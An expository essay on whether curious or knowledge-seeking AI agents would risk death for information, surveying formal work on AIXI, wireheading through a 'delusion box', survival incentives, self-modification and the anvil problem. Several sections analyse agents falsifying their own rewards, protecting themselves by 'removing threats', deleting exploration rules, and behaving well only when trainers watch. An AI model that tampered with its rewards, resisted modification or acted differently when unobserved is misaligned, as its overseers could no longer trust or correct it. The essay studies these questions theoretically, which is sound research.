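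An agent that wants awe may not need to fall into a black hole. According to the John Templeton Foundation, a classroom lesson about black holes can produce the sense of vastness. A convincing simulation might supply the rest of the experience, and an agent able to falsify its own inputs could feel awe whenever it liked. Falling in makes sense for this agent only if no safe substitute works nearly as well.

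Some agents might want the world to contain as much knowledge as possible at some later date, regardless of who holds it. Without a transmitter, such an agent adds nothing by falling into the black hole, and the world loses a researcher. With a transmitter, it can report on the region just outside the horizon, but crossing the horizon adds nothing more. If it can't turn back, it has to weigh the readings it could send against everything it would otherwise have contributed.

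An agent that values what its colleagues learn might well accept dying in a laboratory explosion if the laboratory transmits every reading first. It values an experiment that gives its colleagues 50 bits more than the 30 bits it would gain in the rest of its own career. But the value of the sacrifice depends largely on what the colleagues would have done without it. If they would have found the same result a year later, the agent's death only gets them that result a year sooner.

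### Can a goal be fulfilled after death?

An agent of this last kind dies for something it will never see. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. If he was right that nothing can be good or bad for the dead, dying for other people's future knowledge may seem strange.

Joel Feinberg answered in *Harm to Others* (1984) by distinguishing two meanings of "getting what you want." Satisfaction is a feeling, which ends at death, while fulfilment requires only that what you wanted happens. If a woman spends her life protecting a forest and it is still standing a century later, her desire is fulfilled even though she is no longer alive to feel satisfied.

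The obvious objection is that someone who dies to save a forest isn't there to benefit from its survival, which can't retroactively improve her life. George Pitcher (1984) replied that later events can make something true of a living person without changing them. If the world ended during the next president's term, it would be true today that the current president was the second-to-last, though nothing about the president would have changed. Similarly, a later discovery could make it true that a researcher, while alive, was not working in vain.

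Parfit doubted that fulfilling a desire always benefits the person who has it. Suppose you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want them to be cured. Years later, after you have forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Your desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this has made your life better.

We don't need to settle this dispute to apply decision theory, which concerns only whether the agent prefers one outcome to another. People buy life insurance without first deciding whether the payment will benefit them. But an agent can value events after its death only if its utility function can depend on them. A function that assigns numbers to possible states of the world can include a discovery that someone makes from the agent's data a century later. If the function assigns numbers only to the agent's own history of actions and observations, nothing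 after the last observation can change the total. A reward-driven agent has this second kind of function, so it can't have posthumous goals.

### Daniel Carrión

People often describe Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, as someone who died for knowledge. *Photo Quiz* (Schultz, 2010) repeats the usual version, in which he died in a self-experiment that showed that two diseases were related. The diseases were verruga peruana, which covers the skin in bleeding warts, and Oroya fever, which killed thousands of railway workers in the Andes in the 1870s.

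On 27 August 1885, in a Lima hospital, a doctor helped Carrión inoculate himself in both arms with blood from a patient's wart. He fell ill 21 days later and died on 5 October. The following year his friends published his notes and their own record of his illness as *Verruga Peruana*.

His motive is less certain. Pamo Reyna (2003), in *Daniel Carrión*, argues that he wanted to learn the early symptoms of verruga so that doctors could recognise and treat it before the warts appeared. Cueto (1996), in *Tropical Medicine and Bacteriology in Boston and Peru*, also says he was studying these early symptoms. García-Cáceres (2006), in *Daniel Alcides Carrión*, thinks he meant to show that inoculation could pass the disease from one person to another. None of them thinks he set out to prove that the two diseases were the same. According to his friends, he reached that conclusion on 2 October, when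 he recognised his own illness as the fever that had killed a friend of theirs.

He also did not choose certain death. Pamo Reyna concludes that he never expected to die, because his letters contain plans for the near future. His friends remembered him saying that he had foreseen serious complications, that death didn't frighten him because it wasn't certain, and that his death wouldn't matter if it helped suffering humanity. Their recollections should be treated with some caution, because Cueto reports that his fellow students were campaigning to present him as a hero of science after critics had attacked the experiment and an official had threatened a lawsuit.

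It's hard to say how large a risk Carrión took. *Bartonella bacilliformis*, a review of research on the bacterium that causes both diseases, gives a death rate of 44% to 88% for untreated patients in the feverish phase. But the blood he used came from a wart, and he expected to get warts. Pamo Reyna reports that when the Harvard researcher Richard Strong later inoculated people from warts, they developed only warts.

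Of the four things an agent might value, knowledge existing anywhere seems to fit Carrión's conduct best, although he had personal ambitions too. He was collecting material for a degree, and he resented a Chilean doctor who had published on the disease after seeing only a few tumours. He recorded his symptoms until he was too weak to write, when his friends took over. The day before he died, he told a younger student that it was now up to the others to finish the work.

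The diary served as a transmitter, but much of what he knew was not in it. His friends wrote that he had kept many points about the disease only in his memory, and that some of his notes were so terse that only he could have expanded them.

The surviving evidence was weaker than the legend suggests. Cueto reports that the autopsy couldn't establish whether Carrión had died of Oroya fever or blood poisoning, and Pamo Reyna thinks the cause may never be known. Peruvian doctors came to treat Oroya fever and verruga peruana as one disease, but Strong concluded that they were separate. Carrión died convinced that they had a common origin, and he turned out to be right, but researchers were still arguing about it more than a quarter of a century later.

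## Do formal knowledge-seeking agents try to stay alive?

The agent at the edge of the black hole is hypothetical, but theorists have also defined knowledge-seeking agents precisely enough to prove or argue for claims about their behaviour. Orseau (2011) proposed one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an alternative to AIXI, which depends on what Orseau calls a "teacher" to decide what earns a reward. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau proves that its behaviour approaches the best possible for a certain class of planning horizons.

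A knowledge-seeking agent's goal does not include survival. Whether the agent protects itself anyway depends partly on how its utility function scores learning, and theorists have used three different ways to score it.

### Three ways to score an observation

Let p be the probability that the agent gave to an observation before making it.

- The square utility function gives the observation a score of −p. An observation that the agent was sure of scores −1, and a very surprising one scores just below 0. (The name comes from the average score, which multiplies each probability by itself.)
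- The Shannon utility function gives it −log₂ p. An observation that the agent was sure of scores 0, a one-in-a-thousand observation scores about 10 bits, and there is no upper limit.
- The Kullback–Leibler utility function scores information gain instead of improbability.

The table shows the expected score of a single observation in five situations. The second row uses the coin from earlier, which the agent thinks equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

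| Observation | Square | Shannon | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result the agent is already sure of | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A toss of the coin that may be two-headed | −0.625 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| A look into a sealed box, where a coin lies heads or tails up | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A toss of a coin known to be fair | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A screen of static with 256 equally likely patterns | −0.004 | 8 bits | 0 bits |

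The square and Shannon functions don't distinguish the sealed box from the fair coin, because the agent gives each result a probability of one half in both cases. But only looking into the box answers a question. Both functions give static the best score of all, and they do so at every step.

The two functions have this problem only when some events are random, because they count surprise that learning can't remove. In a world without chance, every observation that the agent failed to predict rules out some of its hypotheses, and the Shannon score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

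Aslanides ran all three agents in a ten-by-ten grid in which one tile produces random observations. The square and Shannon agents got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally. In another run, the Kullback–Leibler agent was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every reachable tile, because it was still slightly unsure what some of the tiles contained.

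Like the agent that seeks prediction errors, a Shannon agent watching static has a strong reason to stay alive. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, its continuation value is 80 bits. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better measure of learning, but it gives an agent less reason to survive once it has learned everything it safely can. A Kullback–Leibler agent in that position, watching the same static, has a continuation value of zero, so it accepts a fatal experiment that offers a tenth of a bit.

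The square function poses another problem because its scores are never positive and someone has to choose a score for death. Martin and colleagues found that changing the scale of an agent's rewards can turn it from suicidal to self-preserving.

### Avoiding traps

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define the Kullback–Leibler agent for environments with randomness. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. A black hole is such a trap, so this result is the closest thing in the formal literature to a proof that a knowledge-seeking agent protects itself.

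The result can't mean that the agent avoids every trap. Suppose it knows everything about its world except for one bit, which it can learn only by stepping into a trap. An agent that maximises expected information gain would step in, because it would gain 1 bit by doing so and nothing by staying out. It normally avoids traps because of the learning it would give up, as in the threshold calculation.

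Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. This could give it another reason to stay alive, because the better it can predict from outside what it would see beyond the horizon, the less it would gain by falling in.

### The delusion box

So far the agent has had honest sensors. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what happens when an agent can tamper with them. They compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

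- a reward-driven agent, which receives between 0 and 1 at each step;
- a goal-seeking agent, which scores 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and counts that score at half for each step of delay;
- a prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation;
- a knowledge-seeking agent with the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), where h is the history so far and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environments consistent with it.

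The last of these is the square function applied to the whole history. As the agent rules out environments, ρ(h) falls and the utility rises towards 0.

Each agent has access to a delusion box, a device that alters its observations before they reach it. At every step the agent chooses both an action in the outside world and a program for the box to run. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent change what it observes, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

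The reward-driven agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculate that it does this at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it would earn honestly. This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that earns 0.5 and 91% for one that earns 0.9. Aslanides found similar behaviour in a reward-driven agent that planned six steps ahead. It searched the grid for a tile that dispensed rewards until a self-modification tile came within six steps, then went straight to it. Every later observation carried the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

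The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself that it has reached its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 4 that the knowledge-seeking agent, at least in an idealised version that already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently. Because the agent wrote the box's program, it learns nothing about the outside world from the output. Suppose the environments containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 0.01, and the true environment has a weight of 0.000001. The agent can't raise its utility above −0.01 by staring at the box, but it can get close to −0.000001 by looking at the real world.

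Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Noise is a serious objection. The agent can predict what its own program will produce, but it can't predict static, and every unpredicted reading lowers ρ(h) because ρ(h) is a sum over deterministic programs. So although the agent won't deceive itself with the box, it could easily spend its life watching static.

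### When the environment can rewrite the agent

As defined so far, these agents cannot die. To make them mortal, Ring and Orseau store each agent's program inside the environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that will run.

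In the simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with only one other program, the "simpleton", which takes the same action forever. The simpleton still receives observations but can't use them to choose actions, so this differs from death in the sense that observations stop.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its own program intact. It scores 1 at each step if its current program is the one it started with, and 0 otherwise. Knowledge is of some use to this agent because understanding dangers helps it avoid them, but it explores only as far as it expects to be safe.

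According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one in which action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or led to a safer place, the agent would never find out.

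Statement 6 combines mortality with the delusion box and concludes that a reward-driven agent behaves like a survival agent. While its program is intact, the reward-driven agent can set the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment turns it into the simpleton, the simpleton sets the box to 0, and the reward is 0 from then on. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is also exactly when the survival agent scores 1. Since the two agents have the same horizon, they behave the same way.

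The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to falsify its reward while letting all other information through, including the true reward, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it turns on the box.

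The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its program, because a simpleton can't choose informative experiments. Ring and Orseau nevertheless claim in Statement 7 that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They argue for this using a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that after a modification this agent receives only zeros, which are easy to predict, so it can be surprised only while its program is intact. But an intact agent can still predict its observations correctly and score 0. Survival is necessary for a high score but doesn't guarantee one, so the agent values survival only as a means.

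Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" and support them with "arguments" because most of them fall short of theorems and proofs. Statement 6 covers a case with only two possible programs, and Statement 7 relies on an analogy with a different agent. Statement 7 also doesn't answer the main question, since an agent that isn't identical to a survival agent might die for knowledge often, rarely or never.

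The knowledge-seeking agent's horizon function counts only the utility it will have a fixed number of steps, m, from now. Environments that the history has ruled out stay ruled out, so a later modification doesn't raise ρ(h) again. The agent therefore keeps full credit for whatever it learned before it became a simpleton.

Suppose that each step of safe research halves ρ(h), which gives the agent 1 bit of information, and that a fatal experiment would divide it by 64, which gives 6 bits. Suppose also that the agent gets only one chance to run the experiment. If m is 5, safe research would divide ρ(h) by only 32, so the agent runs the experiment. If m is 10, safe research would divide it by 1,024, so the agent refuses.

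If the offer stays open, the agent with m = 10 keeps postponing the experiment because its horizon moves forward as time passes. Once safe research can yield no more information, running the experiment now and running it later score equally well. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties lexicographically, so whether this one survives would depend on which action is listed first.

### The Simpleton Gambit

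In these examples, the agent can gain knowledge by giving up its power to act. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced a general version of this trade, the Simpleton Gambit, to examine whether different kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. In the version described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could any other way, but afterwards it can take only a default action. Falling into the black hole is a gambit of this kind in which the reward is information, measured in bits.

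The answers in the table follow from the utility functions in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, assuming each agent uses its present utility function to judge what happens after the change.

| Agent | When it accepts | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-driven | The promised rewards add up to more than it would earn by acting | Raises the price, unless the maximum reward continues forever |
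| Goal-seeking | The gambit reaches its goal sooner than it could | None once the goal is reached, since the goal counts only once |
| Prediction-seeking | Later observations would be easier to predict than if it kept acting | Makes a lasting change worth more and a brief one worth less |
| Knowledge-seeking | It would learn more from the gambit than from acting until its horizon | Raises the price while safe research still teaches it something |
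| Survival | Never | None |

Suppose a reward-driven agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step and looks ten steps ahead, so it expects a total of 6. The reward for a single step can't exceed 1, so the agent refuses an offer of a one-off reward. It accepts if the environment will give the simpleton 0.7 at every step, for a total of 7.

A utility maximiser accepts a genuine offer of this kind by definition, since the payoff is larger than anything else it could get. According to LessWrong, an agent that is mistaken about the offer loses the power to act and receives nothing in return. An agent might still accept an offer that it thinks is probably false. If its future is worth 10 and the offer promises 1,000, it accepts whenever it thinks the offer is more than 1% likely to be genuine. If rewards have no upper limit, a liar can respond to doubt by promising more.

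A Kullback–Leibler agent has some protection against this. Its expected information gain can't exceed its remaining entropy, so an agent with 20 bits of uncertainty can't coherently expect to gain 1,000 bits from any offer. This protection gets stronger as the agent learns, but the agent also has less reason to refuse, because less safe research lies ahead of it.

### Which utility function judges the change?

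All these answers assume that the agent foresees what the change will do to it and judges the result by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what can happen otherwise. The paper considers an agent that can rewrite either its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its utility function, and compares three ways of calculating the value of doing so. The framework also covers knowledge-seeking agents, whose utility function is written as 1 − ρ to keep it between 0 and 1.

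A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives every history the maximum score of 1. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker would therefore give itself the maximum score whether or not it learned anything, and could then stop learning. In the worst case, it would become a survival agent that cares only about continuing to receive these scores. It might instead become indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each outcome would happen.

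An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and not, and it might damage its own circuits by accident. A knowledge-seeking agent that makes this assumption could easily kill itself. For example, the agent in the threshold calculation learns 1 bit a year and ought to demand more than 10 bits for a fatal experiment. If it believes that it will carry on with its research afterwards, it expects to lose only the current year's work, so it accepts any experiment that yields more than 1 bit.

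A "realistic" agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and correctly predicts which policy it will follow later. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function. They count physical damage as self-modification too, such as a Mars rover breaking its computer by driving into a rock, so the theorem rules out much careless self-destruction.

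It doesn't rule out the black hole. In the model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the next policy, and the agent's observations depend only on the first part. An agent can therefore always run an experiment and keep its policy. It can't do this with a fatal experiment, because making the observation destroys the agent. A realistic agent then has to weigh the observation against its own destruction, and it may decide to die.

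Everitt and colleagues also warn that realistic agents may remove their own exploration rules. Designers often make a reward-driven agent try random actions so that it doesn't settle on a wrong view of the world, but this usually lowers its expected reward, so the agent has a reason to delete the rule. A knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason, because its utility function rewards exploring. It would therefore stay curious and keep any willingness to give up its existence for a discovery.

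### Curiosity and control

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) proposes a closer connection between curiosity and self-protection. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting states. An agent that can reliably choose among sixteen distinguishable outcomes has 4 bits of empowerment, while a dead agent has zero.

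Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. In their version, the agent's objective includes a term for the gap between its current policy and the optimal one. They show that an estimate of the agent's empowerment equals its true empowerment minus this gap, so the estimate rises as the agent learns. They conclude that agents may seek power out of curiosity as well as for later rewards. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the one that leaves it more options. It would therefore have a reason to stay out of a black hole even if it expected no further reward outside.

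The algebra seems to support less than this. Suppose that an agent's true empowerment is 2 bits and the gap is 0.5, so the estimate is 1.5. As the agent's policy approaches the optimal one, the gap closes and the estimate rises to the true value, but the agent has no more control over its surroundings than before. The paper is also purely theoretical and doesn't test whether agents of this kind seek control.

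An agent can also learn about things it doesn't control. An astronomer watching a distant star learns a lot about it but can't affect it. Someone in a familiar building with sixteen rooms can choose which one to enter, but learns nothing from going there. A Kullback–Leibler agent that knew the building perfectly would leave it to enter a black hole if it could learn a single bit there. An agent that also valued empowerment might stay, because the choice among sixteen rooms would still give it 4 bits of empowerment.

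## Can such an agent judge its own risk of death?

In the threshold calculations, the agent knew the true probability that an experiment would kill it. A learning agent has to estimate that probability, and it can't learn from having died before. Martin and colleagues show how an agent like AIXI could have such an estimate without anyone programming it to think about death, and prove several theorems about how the agent would behave.

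### Death as missing probability

AIXI's predictions can sum to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers print a few observations and then run on in silence. AIXI can't simply discard these programs, since no algorithm can tell which programs will go on printing forever. Suppose that after some action, programs with 60% of the weight predict a red light, programs with 30% predict a green one, and the remaining 10% print nothing more. The predictions sum to 0.9, and Martin and colleagues treat the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies at this step. In symbols:

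L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action the agent has just taken, and ν(e | h, a) is the predicted probability of observation e. The sum covers every observation that might come next. The loss L depends on the action, so the agent can compare how dangerous its options are.

Their other definition of death, a state the agent can never leave, is equivalent for an agent that maximises reward. To prove this (Theorem 5), they build a copy of the environment that returns a special "death" observation with a reward of 0 whenever the original returns nothing, and then repeats it forever. In the example, the copy shows red with probability 0.6, green with probability 0.3 and death with probability 0.1. Histories without the death observation have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. Histories that contain it earn the same rewards up to the death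 and nothing afterwards, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

The agent behaves as if someone had set the reward for being dead to 0, although nobody did, and it doesn't need a concept of death to do so.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Because of that hidden 0, an agent whose rewards are never negative avoids certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, 0 is better than anything the agent could get by living, so it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8). Martin and colleagues quote David Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation", as it always is for an agent with only negative rewards.

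An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9 values its future at 5, so it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, that value falls to −5, and it prefers to die.

Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference. If all histories last forever, adding c to each reward adds c/(1 − d) to the value of every policy, so the best policy is still the best. But a dead agent stops collecting the constant. If it dies after receiving n rewards, the constant adds only c(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). With c = −1 and d = 0.9, living forever costs the agent 10, while dying after three rewards costs it 2.71. A positive constant therefore works like a wage for staying alive, and a negative one like a tax. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is still harmless, because death stays at 0.)

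Designers can avoid the problem by including the death state explicitly and changing its reward along with the others. If they subtract 1 from every reward, including those in the death state, the agent goes back to preferring life.

### Knowledge seekers with negative scores

Martin and colleagues discuss only rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to knowledge-seeking agents. The square utility function assigns −p to an observation of probability p, so every observation scores below zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that watches tosses of a fair coin forever scores −5. If death is worth 0, dying at once is better than any possible life, and the agent would enter the first deadly trap it found, even if it learned nothing by doing so.

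Adding 1 to each score fixes this, because every observation then scores 1 − p, which is never negative, and death becomes the worst outcome. But learning doesn't require the constant to be exactly 1, and the choice of constant affects how the agent behaves. In the table, the agent can watch a fair coin forever, enter a black hole and receive ten observations that each have 256 equally likely values, or die at once.

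| Option | No constant | Adding 1 | Adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin forever | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Enter the black hole | −0.03 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no constant, the agent dies at once. With a constant of 1 it enters the black hole, and with a constant of 2 it stays outside. Adding 1 stops the agent from seeking death for its own sake, but the agent may still run a fatal experiment. Any larger constant rewards survival, because the agent gets a positive score for being alive even when it learns nothing.

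Ring and Orseau's model of mortality doesn't have this fault, because histories in it never end, so it needs no rule for valuing a history that ends.

The Shannon utility function and expected information gain don't have this fault, because neither can be negative. For agents that use them, death is never worth more than staying alive, though the two are worth the same when the agent expects to learn nothing more. Martin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one action always has a non-zero value, but a knowledge-seeking agent that has learned everything is one of them.

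### Why survivors become confident

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that already knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, including how dangerous it is. In a world without danger, its estimate of its chance of dying correctly falls to zero (Theorem 9), but the estimate can also fall in a dangerous world.

To show this, Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe twin, which divides the missing probability among the possible observations in proportion to their original probabilities. In the example of the lights, the risky world gives red 0.6, green 0.3 and death 0.1, while the twin gives red 2/3 and green 1/3. The twin gives both colours a higher probability, so each time the agent survives a risk, it shifts some of its belief from the risky world to the safe one (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky world, and the agent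 can't update its beliefs after it dies.

Suppose the agent starts by giving even odds to a safe world and one in which each experiment has a 10% chance of killing it. Surviving one experiment multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After the agent survives 20 experiments, the odds are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, so it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11%. Its estimate of the risk of dying in the next experiment has fallen from 5% to 1.1%.

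This affects which experiments the agent accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier formula gives a threshold of (1 + 9p)g for a one-time experiment that replaces a year of safe research. The agent at first requires 1.45 times a year's safe yield, but after surviving 20 times it requires only 1.1 times that yield. If it is in the dangerous world, it should require 1.9 times.

The agent has updated correctly. Imagine 10,000 such agents, half of them in each world. After 20 experiments, all 5,000 in the safe world are alive, along with about 608 in the dangerous one. About 11% of the survivors are therefore in the dangerous world, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The 608 badly underestimate their risk, since they think the next experiment has a 1.1% chance of killing them when the true figure is 10%. But they have made the same observations as the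 other 5,000, so no reasoning from those observations could show them which world they are in.

This defence works only if the agent's starting odds were right. If 9,000 of the 10,000 agents had started in the dangerous world, about 1,094 would survive and outnumber the 1,000 in the safe world. An agent that had initially given the two worlds even odds would still believe it was probably safe.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying tends to zero on the path it actually takes, even if the world is risky (Theorem 11). The proof relies on AIXI giving every computable world a weight of 2^(−K). With these weights, the expected total squared error between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the twin's shortest program. For a program of 100 bits, the limit is 69. An error of 0.1 at every step would reach that limit after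 about 6,900 steps, so the errors have to shrink.

That theorem applies to an agent that survives forever, which few agents in a dangerous world do. With a constant 10% risk of death per experiment, an agent has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100 experiments and zero probability of surviving forever. An agent can have a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the risks it faces shrink towards zero, in which case its confidence is justified. Overconfidence is a problem for agents that have survived for a while but still face real danger.

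A long life also doesn't convince AIXI that nothing could kill it. Martin and colleagues describe a world with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it sees the same things whether or not the cliff is deadly, so its opinion of the cliff doesn't change. Similarly, an agent that spends 20 years studying a black hole from a safe distance doesn't become more confident of surviving a fall just because it is still alive. It might if it believed the dangers were connected. For example, an agent that thinks the world is either safe throughout or dangerous throughout would treat 20 harmless laboratory experiments as evidence about the black hole.

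### The anvil problem

Survival only shifts the odds between the risky world and its safe twin, so the agent's judgment depends heavily on the starting odds. If exempting the agent from death took ten extra bits of program, the safe twin would start with about a thousandth of the risky world's weight. The agent would have to survive 66 experiments, each with a 10% risk of death, before it thought the two equally likely. Critics of AIXI argue that the starting odds instead favor the safe twin, and that AIXI would expect to survive almost anything.

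*Anvil Problem* credits the best-known version of this criticism to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. AIXI chooses each action by assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. It treats its own decision-making as outside the world, so that no event can change it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays the world like a video game, choosing inputs to it from outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to improve. AIXI reasons like Alexei, but any machine that approximated it would be part of the world, like Emmy.

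This mistake could be especially bad for a knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose the agent can learn 1 bit a year outside the black hole and thinks it would learn 2 bits a year inside, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values staying out at 10 bits and falling in at 20, so it falls in. But the black hole may destroy it after it has learned only 3 bits, and an agent that understood this would have stayed out.

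*The Problem with AIXI* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Rob, a critic, and Xia, a fictional defender. Rob argues that death is never the simplest explanation of what AIXI has seen. AIXI's whole past consists of observations, and the shortest program that reproduces them will usually go on to produce more. A program that reproduces them and then stops needs an extra rule, which nothing in the past supports. Xia answers that AIXI would have no trouble predicting endless zeros after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2. Rob accepts this but points out that an agent's life before it reaches a cliff doesn't look like a countdown. Its rewards have gone up and down many times, and every run of zeros so far has ended.

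Rob also makes the stronger claim that AIXI can't think of itself as mortal at all. Martin and colleagues' work answers this well. AIXI already considers programs that stop producing output, and such a program doesn't need a special symbol for death or even an instruction to halt, because it can get stuck in a loop. But this doesn't answer Rob's argument about simplicity, since AIXI can represent its death and still assign it too low a probability to stay away from the anvil.

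Xia's other suggestion is to teach AIXI about danger through its rewards. Its trainers could lower its rewards whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff, so that it learns to stay away without understanding why. Rob has three objections:

- AIXI would learn what its trainers think is deadly, which may not be what is deadly.
- Small, brief punishments don't teach it to fear an endless run of zeros, and it may still think that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff.
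- It would notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and would try the cliff again when nobody was there.

These objections are even stronger for a pure knowledge-seeking agent, because it doesn't care about rewards and would treat a punishment as just another observation to learn from.

Harmless damage to the agent's hardware looks more promising. Xia suggests holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. After enough such lessons, AIXI might learn how physical events change what its body does, and conclude that an anvil would stop its body from doing anything. It could conclude this without believing that its decisions take place in a computer. A knowledge-seeking agent would also need to learn that the damage would end its observations. Covering its camera for an hour would help, but the camera would work again after every such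 lesson.

Xia also replies that new experiences are hard for any learner to predict. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, a parent makes a similar point about children, who would often have killed or maimed themselves if adults hadn't watched over them. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, go further and argue that a single agent without special prior knowledge can't predict a "dead" state it has never encountered. Only evolution, working on many agents, can learn directly from deaths. It has given animals pain and pleasure, which signal whether an individual is getting nearer to death or further from it. Potapov and colleagues also count curiosity as an aid to survival, since knowledge helps an animal stay alive, but a knowledge-seeking agent has curiosity without pain to warn it of danger.

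The comparison with children helps AIXI less than it seems to. A child who has never been hit by an anvil can see what one does to a melon, or hear that someone has died, and apply the lesson to themselves. Rob argues that AIXI can't do this because it doesn't model itself as one of the thinking things in the world. It could predict very accurately what an anvil would do to another robot without expecting the same to happen to itself.

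### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, accepts part of the criticism. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that the original AIXI believes that it interacts with its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They review several attempts to change this. One gives AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that use the device. Such an agent can consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, although it still assumes unlimited computing power.

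Orseau and Ring took the idea furthest, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the program that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Wyeth and Hutter's own proposal, joint AIXI, treats actions and observations as a single sequence and predicts both by the same rules. This is the most direct way to make AIXI model its own behaviour as part of the world, but they found that it can fail even in a very simple world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever learning that rule reliably. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

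Joint AIXI does learn the rule if its designers normalise its predictions, rescaling them at each step so that they sum to 1. It then learns to predict any deterministic world that goes on producing observations. But normalising removes the shortfall from 1, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. An agent with normalised predictions is certain that another observation will always come, so it would need some other way to represent its own destruction, such as an explicit death state.

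### Ignorance instead of death

Missing probability might not mean death. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. They suggest treating it as total ignorance about what comes next.

In the example of the lights, the agent would then have a range of probabilities instead of a single set. Red has a probability of at least 0.6, green at least 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 could belong to either. The agent needs a rule for choosing an action given this range, and Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't sum to 1. Here it amounts to assuming the worst. If red is worth 1 and green 0, the agent assigns the remaining 0.1 to green and values the gamble at 0.6.

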